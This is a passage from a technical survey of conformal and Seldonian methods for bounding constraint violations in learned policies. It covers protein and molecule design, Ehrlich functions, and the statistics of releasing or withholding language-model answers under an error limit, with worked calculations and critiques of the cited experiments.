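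If β grows by a factor c, the capped probability of an action grows by a factor between 1 and c, and so does the normalizer. Their quotient, the action's final probability, can therefore change by at most a factor of c in either direction. Going from β = 2 to β = 3 multiplies the three probabilities by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, all within the permitted range of 0.67 to 1.5. This bound holds for any two policies in any environment, which is why Prinster and colleagues say the agent can enforce the smoothness it needs.

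Stability, however, depends on the calibration data, and clipping doesn't make ε small. Prinster and colleagues note that the correction for their filter, slightly lowering the tolerance, has an analogue for policies. The policy version should be easier to apply because its smoothness constant is always 1.

### Later rounds and approximate weights

The records from the first deployment allow the agent to depart further from the safe policy. Suppose it takes 200 actions with the policy for β = 3, again in the expected proportions. The third action's average probability over all 400 records is then 7%, up from 2% over the first 200. At β = 4, the constrained policy takes this action 13.8% of the time, so each recorded violation has a weight of 2.0, compared with 6.9 using the first 200 records alone. The new records reduce the adjusted risk at β = 4 from 16.7%, which was too high, to 14.2%,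 so the agent may move to β = 4.

The exact weights for this second round are impractical to compute. The policy for β = 3 depended on the first 200 records, so the order of the data now matters, and the exact formula sums the probabilities of every order in which the data could have arrived. Just 20 actions have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Prinster and colleagues replace the formula with the calculation just shown, which treats every past action as an independent draw from a mixture of all past policies. They also estimate w_max as the largest weight in a finite sample of draws, which may miss a rare action with a larger weight.

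The mixture weights are exact only in the first round, when all the records are independent draws from the safe policy. The theorem does not account for the error in later rounds, so for an agent that learns over many rounds, the evidence that the method stays within α comes from experiments.

### What the guarantee leaves to chance

The bound is marginal, meaning it holds on average over calibration samples and situations. In the example, about a quarter of possible 200-record samples lead the method to a policy with a true violation rate above 15%. The operator has only one sample and can't tell whether it is one of these.

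Situations can differ just as much. Suppose one in ten of a reactor's decisions falls during start-up, and the constrained policy violates the constraint in 57% of those decisions and 7% of the others. The average is 12%, which is within the limit even though more than half of start-up decisions violate the constraint. If the plant restarts more often and the share of start-up decisions rises to three in ten, the average becomes 22%. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the method may need recalibration when the mix of situations changes, and they point to statistical tests that can detect such a change as it happens.

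The implementation also assumes that the safe and the optimized policy face the same mix of situations. This is reasonable when decisions don't affect later situations, as with separate questions to a chatbot. The assumption usually fails in a Markov decision process, because actions affect which states come next. For example, a controller that runs a reactor hotter will reach hot states more often. Unlike shields, conformal policy control does not model this effect. An engineer could treat a whole episode as one action, but the likelihood ratio of an episode is the product of the ratios at every step. If each of 50 steps is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, the episode is about 9,100 times as likely, and the worst-case weight would allow almost no departure from the safe policy.

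Finally, the agent must be able to compute the probability of each action under both policies. A language model does this by multiplying the probabilities of successive words or word fragments. A controller that finds its action by solving an optimization problem has no such probabilities. Engineers can instead estimate the ratio of the two probabilities from samples, but this is hard for long sequences, and Prinster and colleagues observe that estimation error voids the formal guarantee of earlier conformal methods.

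### Active learning on three data sets

In active learning, a program chooses which examples to have labelled, so that it can learn a prediction task from few labels. Prinster and colleagues used active learning as a test because the program's choices change its own data at every step. Their three data sets cover the movement of a robot arm (8,192 records), airfoil noise (1,503) and the use of medical services (33,005).

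The optimized policy favoured the records about which the prediction model was most uncertain, making the most uncertain record about 22,000 times as likely as the least uncertain one. The data contain no safety constraint, so the researchers invented one. They measured how well each record fits the main pattern of variation in its data set, and made unusual records likely to count as infeasible. A learner that favours uncertain records tends to choose these unusual ones. The safe policy was the distribution that had supplied the first 48 records, and it favoured typical ones.

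With α = 20%, the constrained learner kept its violation rate at the target on all three data sets while its prediction error fell. In some cases it ended with a lower error than the unconstrained learner. Prinster and colleagues attribute the lower error to avoiding infeasible regions. The test's design also contributed. Infeasible records had noisier labels, so a learner that avoided them got better data.

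The test was small. Only about ten of the first 48 records were used for calibration, and each run added ten records, which went to training or calibration with equal probability. With ten calibration records and no violations, the worst-case term limits a record to about 2.5 times its likelihood under the safe policy, so the constrained learner could move only slightly toward the optimized policy.

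The published settings also raise doubt about whether the safe policy was within the 20% tolerance, as the theorem assumes. Under these settings, half of all records are infeasible on average, and the most typical record is at most 2.7 times as likely to enter the first sample as the least typical. Even if every feasible record had this full advantage, infeasible ones would make up 1/(1 + 2.7), or 27%, of the draws. Either the description leaves out a detail or the experiment started outside the theorem's conditions, in which case its success is little evidence for the theorem.

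### Constrained Bayesian optimization

The other test compared the method with a standard algorithm for Bayesian optimization under an unknown yes-or-no constraint. The task was to find the maximum of the Townsend function, an artificial function of two variables. The algorithm models the objective with a Gaussian process and the constraint with a classifier. It draws each trial at random, favouring points likely to bring an improvement, and a temperature setting controls how strongly. The safe policy was a bell-shaped distribution that lay mostly inside the feasible region but away from the optimum.

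The standard algorithm's violation rate was far above the 40% tolerance at all three temperatures (2.0, 1.0 and 0.1). Lower temperatures seemed to reduce it slightly in the early rounds, but a user would have to find a suitable temperature by trial and error, if one exists. Adding conformal policy control kept the violation rate well below 40% at every temperature. The results were as good as the standard algorithm's or slightly better, possibly because the controlled version wasted fewer trials on infeasible points.

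The comparison is somewhat uneven, because only the constrained version received a safe policy and a risk tolerance. It shows that the method can be added to an existing exploration algorithm without changing it, but not that the method beats SafeOpt or LoSBO, which also start from known safe points. A tolerance of 40% suits a search in which a violation wastes a trial, but would be far too high for a reactor. The paper's remaining experiment, on artificial biological sequences, also concerns violations that mainly waste trials.

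### Certifying a policy or regulating it

An older line of work handles selection bias by keeping some of the data out of the selection. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where a value above 0 is unacceptable, and the algorithm a must turn the data D into a solution that satisfies

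$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a candidate policy and the other to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the bound is at most 0, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the old policy. Since the second part had no influence on the choice, a candidate that looked good only by chance on the first part has no advantage in the test.

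Thomas and colleagues tried this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy sets the insulin dose before each meal, and a new policy was not allowed to make dangerously low blood sugar more common than it was under the existing one. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made it more common, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains language models using the same data split, safety test and option to refuse.

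The Seldonian guarantee must hold with high probability, which takes more data than a marginal guarantee. In the three-action example, four violations in 200 draws give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 4.5% on the safe policy's true violation rate. The policy for β = 3 takes the harmful action six times as often, so the upper bound on its violation rate is about 27%. A Seldonian test with a limit of 15% would reject this policy even if it used all 200 records. Conformal policy control deploys the policy, whose true violation rate is 12%.

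The two methods also differ in how they handle a policy that fails the safety test. A Seldonian algorithm would reject the optimized policy in the example, leaving the operator with the safe policy and no improvement. Conformal policy control still uses the optimized policy but limits how often the agent follows it, which Prinster and colleagues describe as regulating a policy instead of certifying it.

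An engineer could combine the two approaches by choosing β on one half of the records and running a Seldonian test of the clipped policy on the other half. That would give a high-probability guarantee for a regulated policy, but it would require a smaller β or a much larger set of records.

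## Designing biological sequences and molecules

When a program designs proteins, violating a constraint usually wastes a laboratory test but harms nobody. The typical violation is an infeasible design, such as a protein that cells cannot produce. Engineers can therefore tolerate violation rates that would be unacceptable for a reactor, and they often care more about how many designs succeed.

### The design loop and the price of a violation

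A design campaign proceeds in rounds. A model proposes sequences, such as the strings of amino acids that make up proteins. A laboratory makes the proteins and runs an assay, a test that measures a property such as how tightly they bind to a virus. Engineers then retrain the model on the results for the next round. *Forecasting labels under distribution-shift for machine-guided sequence design* (Wheelock, Malina and colleagues, 2022) reports that checking designs takes many months and a lot of labour. To run fewer tests, engineers often use a second model, the proxy, to predict the assay's result, and the laboratory makes only the candidates with the best predictions.

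Many sequences fail before they can be measured. In *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms*, Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues (2024) give the example of a protein made of random amino acids. It does not fold into a definite shape, so the laboratory can't purify it and learns nothing about how well it binds.

If a share v of the proposals is infeasible, each usable measurement takes 1/(1 − v) attempts on average, which is 1.25 attempts at a violation rate of 20%, 2.5 at 60% and 5 at 80%. An engineer can weigh the extra attempts against the chance of better designs, and infeasible proposals do not stop the next round. A burst reactor vessel, by contrast, ends the experiment and may injure someone. A limit on infeasible designs also does not protect against molecules that are easy to make but toxic, which would need a separate constraint.

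### Feedback covariate shift

A proxy tends to make its largest errors on sequences unlike its training data, and a design procedure that looks for record-high predictions will often pick such sequences. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named this situation feedback covariate shift. The training sequences are independent draws from one distribution, and the data from them determine a new distribution from which the procedure draws its designs. The relation between a sequence and its measured property, which the researchers call its fitness, stays the same. Feedback covariate shift differs from ordinary covariate shift because the new distribution depends on the data that the analyst uses to estimate the proxy's errors.

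Their method gives each designed sequence a set of plausible fitness values. To decide whether a value y belongs in the set, the software pretends that y is the true fitness and adds the design to the n training examples. It then leaves out each of the n + 1 examples in turn, trains the proxy on the others, and records the error on the example it left out. Each error gets a weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{\tilde p(X_i;\,D_{-i})}{p(X_i)},$$

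where p is the distribution of the training sequences, D₋ᵢ is the set of the other n examples, and p̃(·; D₋ᵢ) is the distribution of designs that the procedure would have produced from them. The weight therefore reflects how readily the procedure would have designed example i if it had learned from all the others. The value y stays in the set if the design's own error is no larger than the weighted 1 − α quantile of all the errors. The set contains the true fitness with probability at least 1 − α, on average over training data and designs.

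If the design accounts for more than a fraction α of the total weight, its error cannot exceed the quantile, so the set contains every possible fitness. With 96 training examples of average weight 1 and α = 10%, this happens to a design with a weight of 11. Conformal policy control imposes nearly the same limit on an agent that has recorded no violations.

The calculation normally requires a separate proxy for every pair of example and candidate value. With 384 training sequences and about 110 candidate values, that is more than 42,000 proxies. For some simple models, including ridge regression, the prediction changes linearly with y, so 385 proxies are enough.

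Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Another team had already measured all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, so every possible design had a known result. The researchers trained a proxy on 96, 192 or 384 sequences and drew designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ more strongly favored designs predicted to be bright. In 2,000 trials per setting on blue fluorescence, the sets' coverage met the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. At the largest λ, 6, with 192 or fewer training sequences, however, many sets were useless because they covered the whole range of brightness in the data.

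For red fluorescence, raising λ above 2 made it less likely that a design's entire set lay above the brightness of one of the original proteins. Predicted brightness kept rising, so an engineer looking only at predictions would have seen no reason to stop raising λ.

A second test used about 8.5 million variants of a virus shell that can deliver gene therapy. Coverage was again close to 90%. The sets barely grew between λ = 1 and λ = 4, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of designs had an infinite set.

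Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using the sets to choose λ. The guarantee holds only for a procedure fixed in advance, so it does not cover that choice. It also does not cover picking individual designs by their sets. If a laboratory makes only designs whose whole set lies above the natural protein's fitness, well over 10% of those sets may be wrong.

### Ehrlich functions

Prinster and colleagues made the choice of policy part of the calibration and tested this on an artificial design problem built from Ehrlich functions. Stanton and colleagues invented these functions because complete tables of measurements exist only for small sets of sequences, and physical simulators are slow and sometimes give high scores to useless designs. An Ehrlich function takes almost no time to compute, and its best possible score is always 1.

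The function defines feasibility with a table of which letters may follow each letter, and a single forbidden pair makes the whole sequence infeasible. An alphabet of 32 letters gives about 10⁴⁸ sequences of length 32. If each letter had four forbidden successors, only 1.6% of random sequences would be feasible, because all 31 neighbouring pairs must be allowed.

A feasible sequence earns its score by containing motifs, which are short patterns with fixed gaps. A motif might require four particular letters at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, counted from any starting point. In the original version, the score is

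$$f(x) = \begin{cases} h_1(x)\,h_2(x)\cdots h_c(x) & \text{if every neighbouring pair is allowed,}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where h_i is the largest share of motif i that appears at any one starting point. With four motifs of length four, a sequence that has three letters of each motif scores 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Completing one motif raises the score to 0.42, and completing the last one raises it from 0.75 to 1. The value of a change thus depends on the rest of the sequence, as it often does in real proteins. A later version can also reshape each motif's share before multiplying.

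Larger changes to a sequence are more likely to make it infeasible. In the example with four forbidden successors, a sequence stays feasible about 77% of the time after one random substitution, but only about 9% of the time after nine scattered ones. Chen, Stanton and colleagues (2024) saw a similar effect in *Generalists vs. Specialists* with language models trained on the task. When the models changed more than 30% of a sequence, less than 20% of the results were feasible.

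### The sequence experiment of conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues used the function with an alphabet of 32 letters, sequences of length 32 and four motifs of length four. They started from a single feasible sequence and ran ten rounds of a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines the best sequences found so far. This produced about 100,000 scored sequences. They then collected pairs of sequences that differed by at most nine edits and in which one scored better than the other.

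A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learned from these pairs to turn a sequence into a better one. It had 14 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The trained model served as the safe policy.

The researchers optimized the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model two proposals for the same starting sequence and trains it to favour the higher-scoring one. They ran 20 rounds, each starting from ten sequences, two from the original set and eight from the best found so far. Conformal policy control restricted each newly tuned model before it made its proposals. An infeasible proposal counted as a loss of 1. The starting sequences changed between rounds, but a proposal's feasibility doesn't depend on its starting sequence.

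DPO was a deliberately difficult choice because Chen and colleagues had found that models tuned with it proposed infeasible sequences more and more often. The probability of both the preferred and the rejected sequences fell during training, so the model must have shifted probability to sequences outside its training data, many of which were probably infeasible.

Without control, the share of infeasible designs soon passed 80%. Control kept that share close to the chosen tolerance α, while the average score still improved over the rounds. When α was above 0.6, the controlled model ended slightly ahead of the uncontrolled one. Prinster and colleagues think the controlled model wasted fewer evaluations.

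The arithmetic supports this explanation. At a violation rate of 80%, 100 evaluations yield 20 usable scores, and at 65% they yield 35, or 75% more data. But the restriction also keeps the model closer to its old policy, which probably cancelled much of the benefit and may explain why the gain was not larger.

### What a tolerance above 60% can show

The theorem does not cover the approximate weights that the method uses, so the experiment provides useful evidence about them. Over 20 rounds with a language model, the infeasible share still varied with α.

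The evidence about safety is much weaker. A tolerance above 60% lets most proposals fail, and it makes it easy to meet the theorem's first assumption, that the safe policy is itself within the limit. A violation rate of 1% keeps a policy much closer to the safe one, so someone who needs that rate learns little from this evidence.

The comparison also favours the method because the uncontrolled model used a training procedure known to handle feasibility badly. On a function with the same settings, Chen and colleagues found the best possible sequence with two other approaches, neither of which needed conformal calibration. One was a new training objective for a language model. The other was LaMBO-2, a specialised design program that produced the most feasible and varied sequences with a model of only 314,000 parameters, but had to be tuned for each function. An engineer could combine either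 approach with conformal policy control if the probabilities of its proposals can be computed, but nobody has shown that control would still improve the results.

Ehrlich functions are also simpler than biology. Stanton and colleagues left out measurement noise, competing goals and environmental disturbances because these do not change the basic search problem, but they may matter more for calibration. An Ehrlich function definitively classifies a sequence as feasible or infeasible, whereas a real protein may fail to appear in one batch of cells and appear in another. The recorded losses would then contain errors, and the guarantee would apply only to the recorded failures. The rule about neighbouring letters is also easier to learn than whether a protein will fold, which can depend on positions far apart in the sequence.

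### A batch with at least one success

Drug designers may accept a high failure rate if one molecule works. *CONFHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) checks whether a batch of generated molecules contains at least one hit, meaning a molecule with the desired property. If the evidence is strong enough, it then narrows the batch.

The ConfHit method starts from molecules already known to be inactive. If a new batch contains no hit, its molecules should resemble the inactive ones, apart from differences between the old and new sources. ConfHit therefore mixes the two groups, draws many random batches of the same size, and compares the highest predicted activity in each with that in the real batch. If 4 of 99 random batches score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/100, or 5%, ignoring the difference in sources. This is the chance of a result at least this good if the batch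 contains no hit. To correct for the difference in sources, ConfHit weights each random batch by the product of its molecules' likelihood ratios.

To shorten the list, ConfHit tests the first molecule, then the first two, and so on, and returns the first group whose p-value is at most α. It doesn't need the stricter threshold that testing many groups usually requires, because it raises p-values where necessary so that they never increase as the group grows. If ConfHit accepts a group without a hit, it therefore also accepts the longest group without a hit. The probability of an error is thus the probability of accepting that longest group, which is at most α.

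Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested ConfHit with five generative models on two tasks, improving a known molecule and finding molecules that fit a given protein. The error rate stayed close to or below the target. On the protein task, with α = 10% and batches of 15, the shortened lists averaged about four molecules. A standard correction for testing each molecule separately returned nothing for nearly every protein, while ConfHit with the best generative model returned nothing for only 16% of them. Without the likelihood ratios, the error rate exceeded strict targets for some models.

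The software had to estimate those ratios, so the exact guarantee does not apply to the experiments. Errors can also multiply within a batch. If the estimated ratio is 10% too high for all 15 molecules in one random batch and correct for the rest, the weight of that batch is 4.2 times too large. Laghuvarapu and colleagues proved a bound on the effect of these errors, but it depends on the unknown true ratios, so they suggest practical checks, such as testing whether the weights make the average features of old and new molecules match. They also acknowledge that the method could help someone design harmful compounds.

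### Choosing designs and choosing design procedures

Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès developed conformal selection, which takes a pool of candidates and selects those likely to exceed a threshold. It keeps the expected proportion of selected candidates that fall short at or below a chosen level. This suits a company that wants to test part of an existing chemical library. But the basic method assumes an exchangeable pool, and an engineer designing new proteins must first decide which procedure should generate the candidates.

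*Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) presents a method for choosing a design procedure. The engineer lists possible procedures, which may differ in their models or in how far they depart from known sequences, and sets a criterion for success. For example, the criterion might require at least 10% of the designs to outperform the wild type, the natural version of the protein. The method returns the procedures it can show to meet the criterion, or none.

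For each procedure, it generates N designs and estimates the share that succeed as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(\hat y_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\big(g(y_j)-g(\hat y_j)\big).$$

Here ŷ is a predicted fitness, y is a measured one, and g is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The first sum uses predictions for the new designs. The second sum corrects for errors in those predictions, using n measured sequences that the proxy did not train on, weighted by their likelihood ratios w_j. If the proxy predicts success for 30% of the designs, but its predicted success rate on the weighted measurements is 12 percentage points too high, the estimate is 18%.

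The method then tests whether the estimate is far enough above the criterion. With 200 procedures and a failure probability δ of 10%, each test can have an error probability of at most 0.05%, so the estimate must exceed the 10% criterion by about 3.3 standard errors. An estimate of 18% passes if its standard error is 2 points but fails if it is 3 points. Bold procedures have more variable weights and larger standard errors, so the method tends to reject them unless their advantage is clear.

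If the likelihood ratios are exact, every procedure the method returns meets the criterion with probability at least 1 − δ. The engineer can then choose among them for other reasons, such as variety. In simulated protein design tasks with known ratios, the error rate was always below δ. With estimated ratios the guarantee no longer applies, but the method still picked successful procedures more effectively than the alternative methods did. An adapted conformal method with a similar guarantee did not select any procedures.

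The same designs can meet one of these guarantees and fail another. Suppose that in a batch of 100 designs, 65 are infeasible and four outperform the wild type.

| Method | Example of a requirement | Does this batch meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal policy control | On average, at most 70% of designs are infeasible | Yes, 65% are |
| ConfHit | With probability at least 90%, the batch contains a hit | Yes, it contains four |
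| Conformal selection | On average, at most 10% of selected designs fall short | No, 96% do |
| Fannjiang and Park | With probability at least 90%, the procedure's success rate is 10% or more | Probably not, since only 4% succeeded |

### Likelihood ratios and cautious search

Weighting requires likelihood ratios, which are available only for some design methods. Some of the cheapest laboratory methods randomize the amino acid at each position independently, with probabilities that the engineer sets, so the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each position. But many design programs repeatedly alter a sequence and keep the improvements, and there is no formula for the probability of the resulting sequence.

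Engineers can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell designs from training sequences. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a sequence a 90% chance of being a design, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Design suits this method because a computer can often generate as many examples as the classifier needs. *Beyond the training set*, by Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), uses such a classifier to keep designs close to trusted data. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) warns that these estimates become less reliable as designs move further from the training data, especially with long protein sequences.

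Other methods limit the search without calculating an error rate. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* keeps proposals close to known good sequences and allows smaller departures where the proxy is uncertain. This makes it harder for the generator to exploit the proxy's mistakes, and it improved results on DNA, RNA and protein tasks. The method has no statistical guarantee, so an engineer can make the search more cautious but can't predict the violation rate. That may be enough for a campaign in which failures only cost money.

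### Laboratory evidence

The experiments with conformal policy control, ConfHit and algorithm selection produced no new molecules in a laboratory. Computer programs judged ConfHit's hits, for instance by estimating how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, and Laghuvarapu and colleagues say that laboratory confirmation is still missing. In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues used real measurements, but only of sequences that laboratories had already made, and they added simulated noise. Chen and colleagues report that LaMBO-2 has passed laboratory tests in antibody design, but LaMBO-2 relies on learned predictions of feasibility rather than a calibrated limit.

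A laboratory could test the limit on infeasible designs fairly easily. With a tolerance of 60%, it could measure the violation rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points by testing 200 designs, far fewer than the 100,000 variants in the experiments Wheelock and colleagues describe.

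## Language models that answer only when the error bound allows it

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that runs its own language model to answer clinical questions. Unlike a failed protein in a laboratory, a wrong answer can't be discarded once a doctor has read it. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. Conformal policy control would change how often the model gives each answer. Conformal selective acting (CSA) instead leaves the model unchanged and decides whether to release or withhold each answer in turn.

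Engineers train such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward whenever a program, the verifier, accepts its answer. They often continue training after deployment. When they do, this month's answers come from a different model than last month's, so the two sets of answers are not exchangeable.

### Which error rate the method limits

For each question, the model produces five answers, and the most common one becomes the candidate. The candidate's score is based on how many of the five answers disagree with it, adjusted using separate data so that higher scores go with more failures. CSA releases the candidate if its score is at or below the current threshold, which CSA picks from a list of 15. If no threshold has passed its test, CSA withholds every answer.

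The verifier also checks the answers that CSA withholds. Without those checks, CSA would have no evidence about looser thresholds and could never move to one. A cautious shield similarly prevents the agent from collecting the data that would show an action is safe.

If the check is fast enough to run before an answer is released, the hospital doesn't need CSA, because it can withhold every answer that fails. CSA allows for delayed results, so it is useful when the result of the check comes after the answer is released. In most of the experiments, the verifier compared answers with an answer key, which nobody has for a new question.

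The limit applies to the failure rate among released answers:

$$R_T = \frac{\text{released answers that fail, up to time } T}{\text{released answers, up to time } T}.$$

The failure rate here excludes withheld answers, whereas Emmenegger and colleagues counted them as safe. An earlier method, A-RCPS, limits failures as a share of all questions. When Khosravi and Huo tested it on artificial data with a limit of 10%, failures made up 4.2% of all questions but 14.7% of released answers.

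### Why repeated checks need a different test

Suppose the limit α is 20% and a threshold's true failure rate is exactly 20%, so any finding that the rate is below the limit is wrong. An ordinary test at the 5% level accepts the threshold after 14 answers with no failures, after 22 with at most one, or after 30 with at most two. Each of these results has a probability between 4.4% and 4.8%. An operator who checks at all three points and accepts the threshold the first time it passes has an 8.6% chance of accepting it. An operator who never stops checking is practically certain to accept it eventually.

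CSA instead runs a betting test for each threshold, with a gambler like the one behind confidence sequences. The gambler starts with wealth W = 1 and bets that the failure rate is below α. Each answer that the threshold would release changes the wealth to

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,(1 - b_t X_t), \qquad X_t = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if the answer fails,}\\ -\alpha & \text{if it passes.}\end{cases}$$

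The gambler chooses the stake b_t before seeing the result. If the true failure rate p is at least α, the average of X_t is p − α, which is not negative, so the gambler's expected wealth cannot grow.

Ville's inequality follows from this. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching a wealth of 300. The expected wealth at any later time is still at most 1. Because wealth is never negative, the expected wealth is also at least 300P, where P is the probability that the gambler has reached 300 by then. So P is at most 1/300, however long the game lasts.

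With 15 thresholds and δ = 10%, CSA certifies a threshold once its gambler holds 300 units. The chance that CSA certifies any unsafe threshold is at most 15/300, or 5%. CSA then uses the loosest certified threshold.

The stake is the gap between α and the failure rate so far, divided by (1 − α)² and capped at 1/(2(1 − α)). If the failure rate so far is at or above α, the gambler stakes nothing. With α = 20%, a run might begin like this:

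| Answer | Failure rate before it | Stake | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | Pass | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.313 | Pass | 1.063 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.313 | Pass | 1.129 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.313 | Fail | 0.847 |
| 5 | 25% | 0 | Pass | 0.847 |
| 6 | 20% | 0 | Pass | 0.847 |
| 7 | 16.7% | 0.052 | Pass | 0.856 |

Without any failures, the gambler would reach 300 after 96 answers. At the hospital's limit of 5%, the stakes are so small that this takes about 2,060 flawless answers, and a model with a steady failure rate of 2.6% would need about 9,000. Answers checked before deployment can count toward the total. Khosravi and Huo proved that no test can make this waiting time grow more slowly as the gap narrows. But at α = 5% their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 40, so a better choice of stakes could still make the wait much shorter.

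### The theorem and its assumptions

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate satisfies, at every time T at once,

$$R_T \le \alpha + \bar\nu_T + \text{a term that shrinks roughly as } 1/\sqrt{N_T},$$

where N_T is the number of released answers and ν̄_T is an allowance for the model getting worse. With δ = 10%, as in the experiments, the confidence is 80%.

Any such bound needs an extra term, because the first released answer may fail, which would make R_T 100%. With the proof's constants, this term is about 18 percentage points after 100 released answers, 6 after 1,000 and 2 after 10,000. After the first 1,000 released answers, the hospital's guarantee is therefore about 11%, not the 5% in its contract.

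The questions can come in any order and need not be exchangeable. The theorem assumes that engineers update the model and the score only between questions, and that looser thresholds never have lower failure rates. Its strongest assumption is that a threshold, once safe, stays safe. The gambler's wealth reflects only past questions, so an old certificate remains in force even if an update doubles the failure rate. A second version of CSA cancels all certificates at scheduled times, but re-establishing them takes roughly 100 to 400 questions each time.

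### Experiments with fixed and changing models

The table shows results on 13 combinations of questions and models. In the last five, engineers trained the model on its own correct answers after every 100 questions. All the models are small, and those whose names give a size have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Model | Limit α | Failures if it answers everything | Failures among released answers | Share released |
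|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical exams | Fleming-R1 | 20% | 31.5% | 11.4% | 39.4% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | Fleming-R1 | 20% | 23.9% | 15.1% | 63.5% |
| TAT-QA, financial reports | Fin-R1 | 20% | 25.7% | 8.2% | 49.9% |
| MedNLI, clinical notes | Fleming-R1 | 20% | 21.0% | 6.7% | 28.9% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 5% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 71.7% |
| HEAD-QA, health licensing exams | Fleming-R1 | 20% | 26.0% | 16.2% | 62.2% |
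| ARC-Challenge, science | Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 10.0% | 7.8% | 56.2% |
| CaseHOLD, case law | Saul-7B | 25% | 34.0% | 20.3% | 49.8% |
| MedQA, with updates | Med42-8B | 25% | 28.7% | 19.8% | 52.0% |
| HEAD-QA, with updates | Med42-8B | 30% | 28.5% | 27.2% | 90.9% |
| ARC-Challenge, with updates | Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 19.0% | 10.1% | 64.7% |
| CaseHOLD, with updates | Saul-7B | 35% | 38.3% | 28.5% | 59.7% |
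| MATH, competition problems, with updates | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40% | 51.2% | 32.2% | 53.3% |

For the fixed models, Khosravi and Huo tried six limits on each of the eight data sets, with ten runs per setting. They counted a violation if the running failure rate exceeded α at any time after the first 500 released answers. CSA had no violations in 480 runs, but it withheld every answer in 15 of the 48 settings. At the limits in the table, ordinary conformal risk control withheld every answer on six of the eight data sets. Each run went through the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so these tests involved no change over time.

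The tests with updates were supposed to add such change, and CSA again had no violations, this time in 100 runs. However, the researchers replayed the recorded answers five times in shuffled order, which mixed answers from before and after each update. On the MATH problems, the estimated safe threshold also became stricter after three of the seven updates, contrary to the theorem's main assumption. If the total drift measured there, 0.40, is entered into the theorem as a single period, the guaranteed limit rises from 40% to 80%. Some of that drift is probably noise, because each estimate used only 100 problems.

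In the same test, the highest running failure rate after the first 500 released answers was 57.7%. Khosravi and Huo did not count this as a violation because here they allowed for the theorem's extra term. But without drift, the constants in their proof permit only about 49% at that point.

Results also varied widely around the average, depending on problem difficulty. CSA released answers to 88% of the easiest MATH problems and 6% of the hardest. Of the answers it released to the hardest problems, 49% were wrong, above the 40% limit.

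In 16 tests with deliberately unfavourable question orders, CSA had no violations in 160 runs but withheld every answer in nine of the tests. The abstract's statement that CSA both met the limit and kept answering in every setting is therefore wrong. CSA also did worse when the verifier checked only some of the answers. When it checked a random tenth, the first certificate took 705 questions on average instead of 70, and six of 20 runs violated the limit, compared with one of 20 under full checking.

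### The least a system must withhold

A model that fails too often can't meet a strict limit without withholding many answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Let μ be the average loss if the system releases everything, M the largest possible loss, and p the share of answers it releases. Released answers contribute at most αp to μ, and withheld ones at most M(1 − p). So

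$$\mu \le \alpha p + M(1-p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

Suppose 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the limit on errors among the answers given is 10%. The system must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers. Even with a perfect score, which picks out all the wrong answers first, it must withhold 16, leaving 8 errors among 84. No better test or larger calibration set can lower this minimum. If the score carries no information about errors, the system has to withhold everything.

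On MedQA, the model's failure rate is 31.5%, so CSA must withhold at least 14.4% of answers to keep the failure rate among the rest within the 20% limit. It withheld 60.6%. The excess comes from an imperfect score, the wait for certification and the small number of thresholds.

### How often certification succeeds

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and limit. The six models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the limits ranged from 5% to 20%. The tasks were finding names in text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting data into JSON.

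Three bounds competed on the same calibration data. The simplest, Hoeffding's, adds a margin to the average loss R̂ of the n calibration answers that a threshold would release:

$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha.$$

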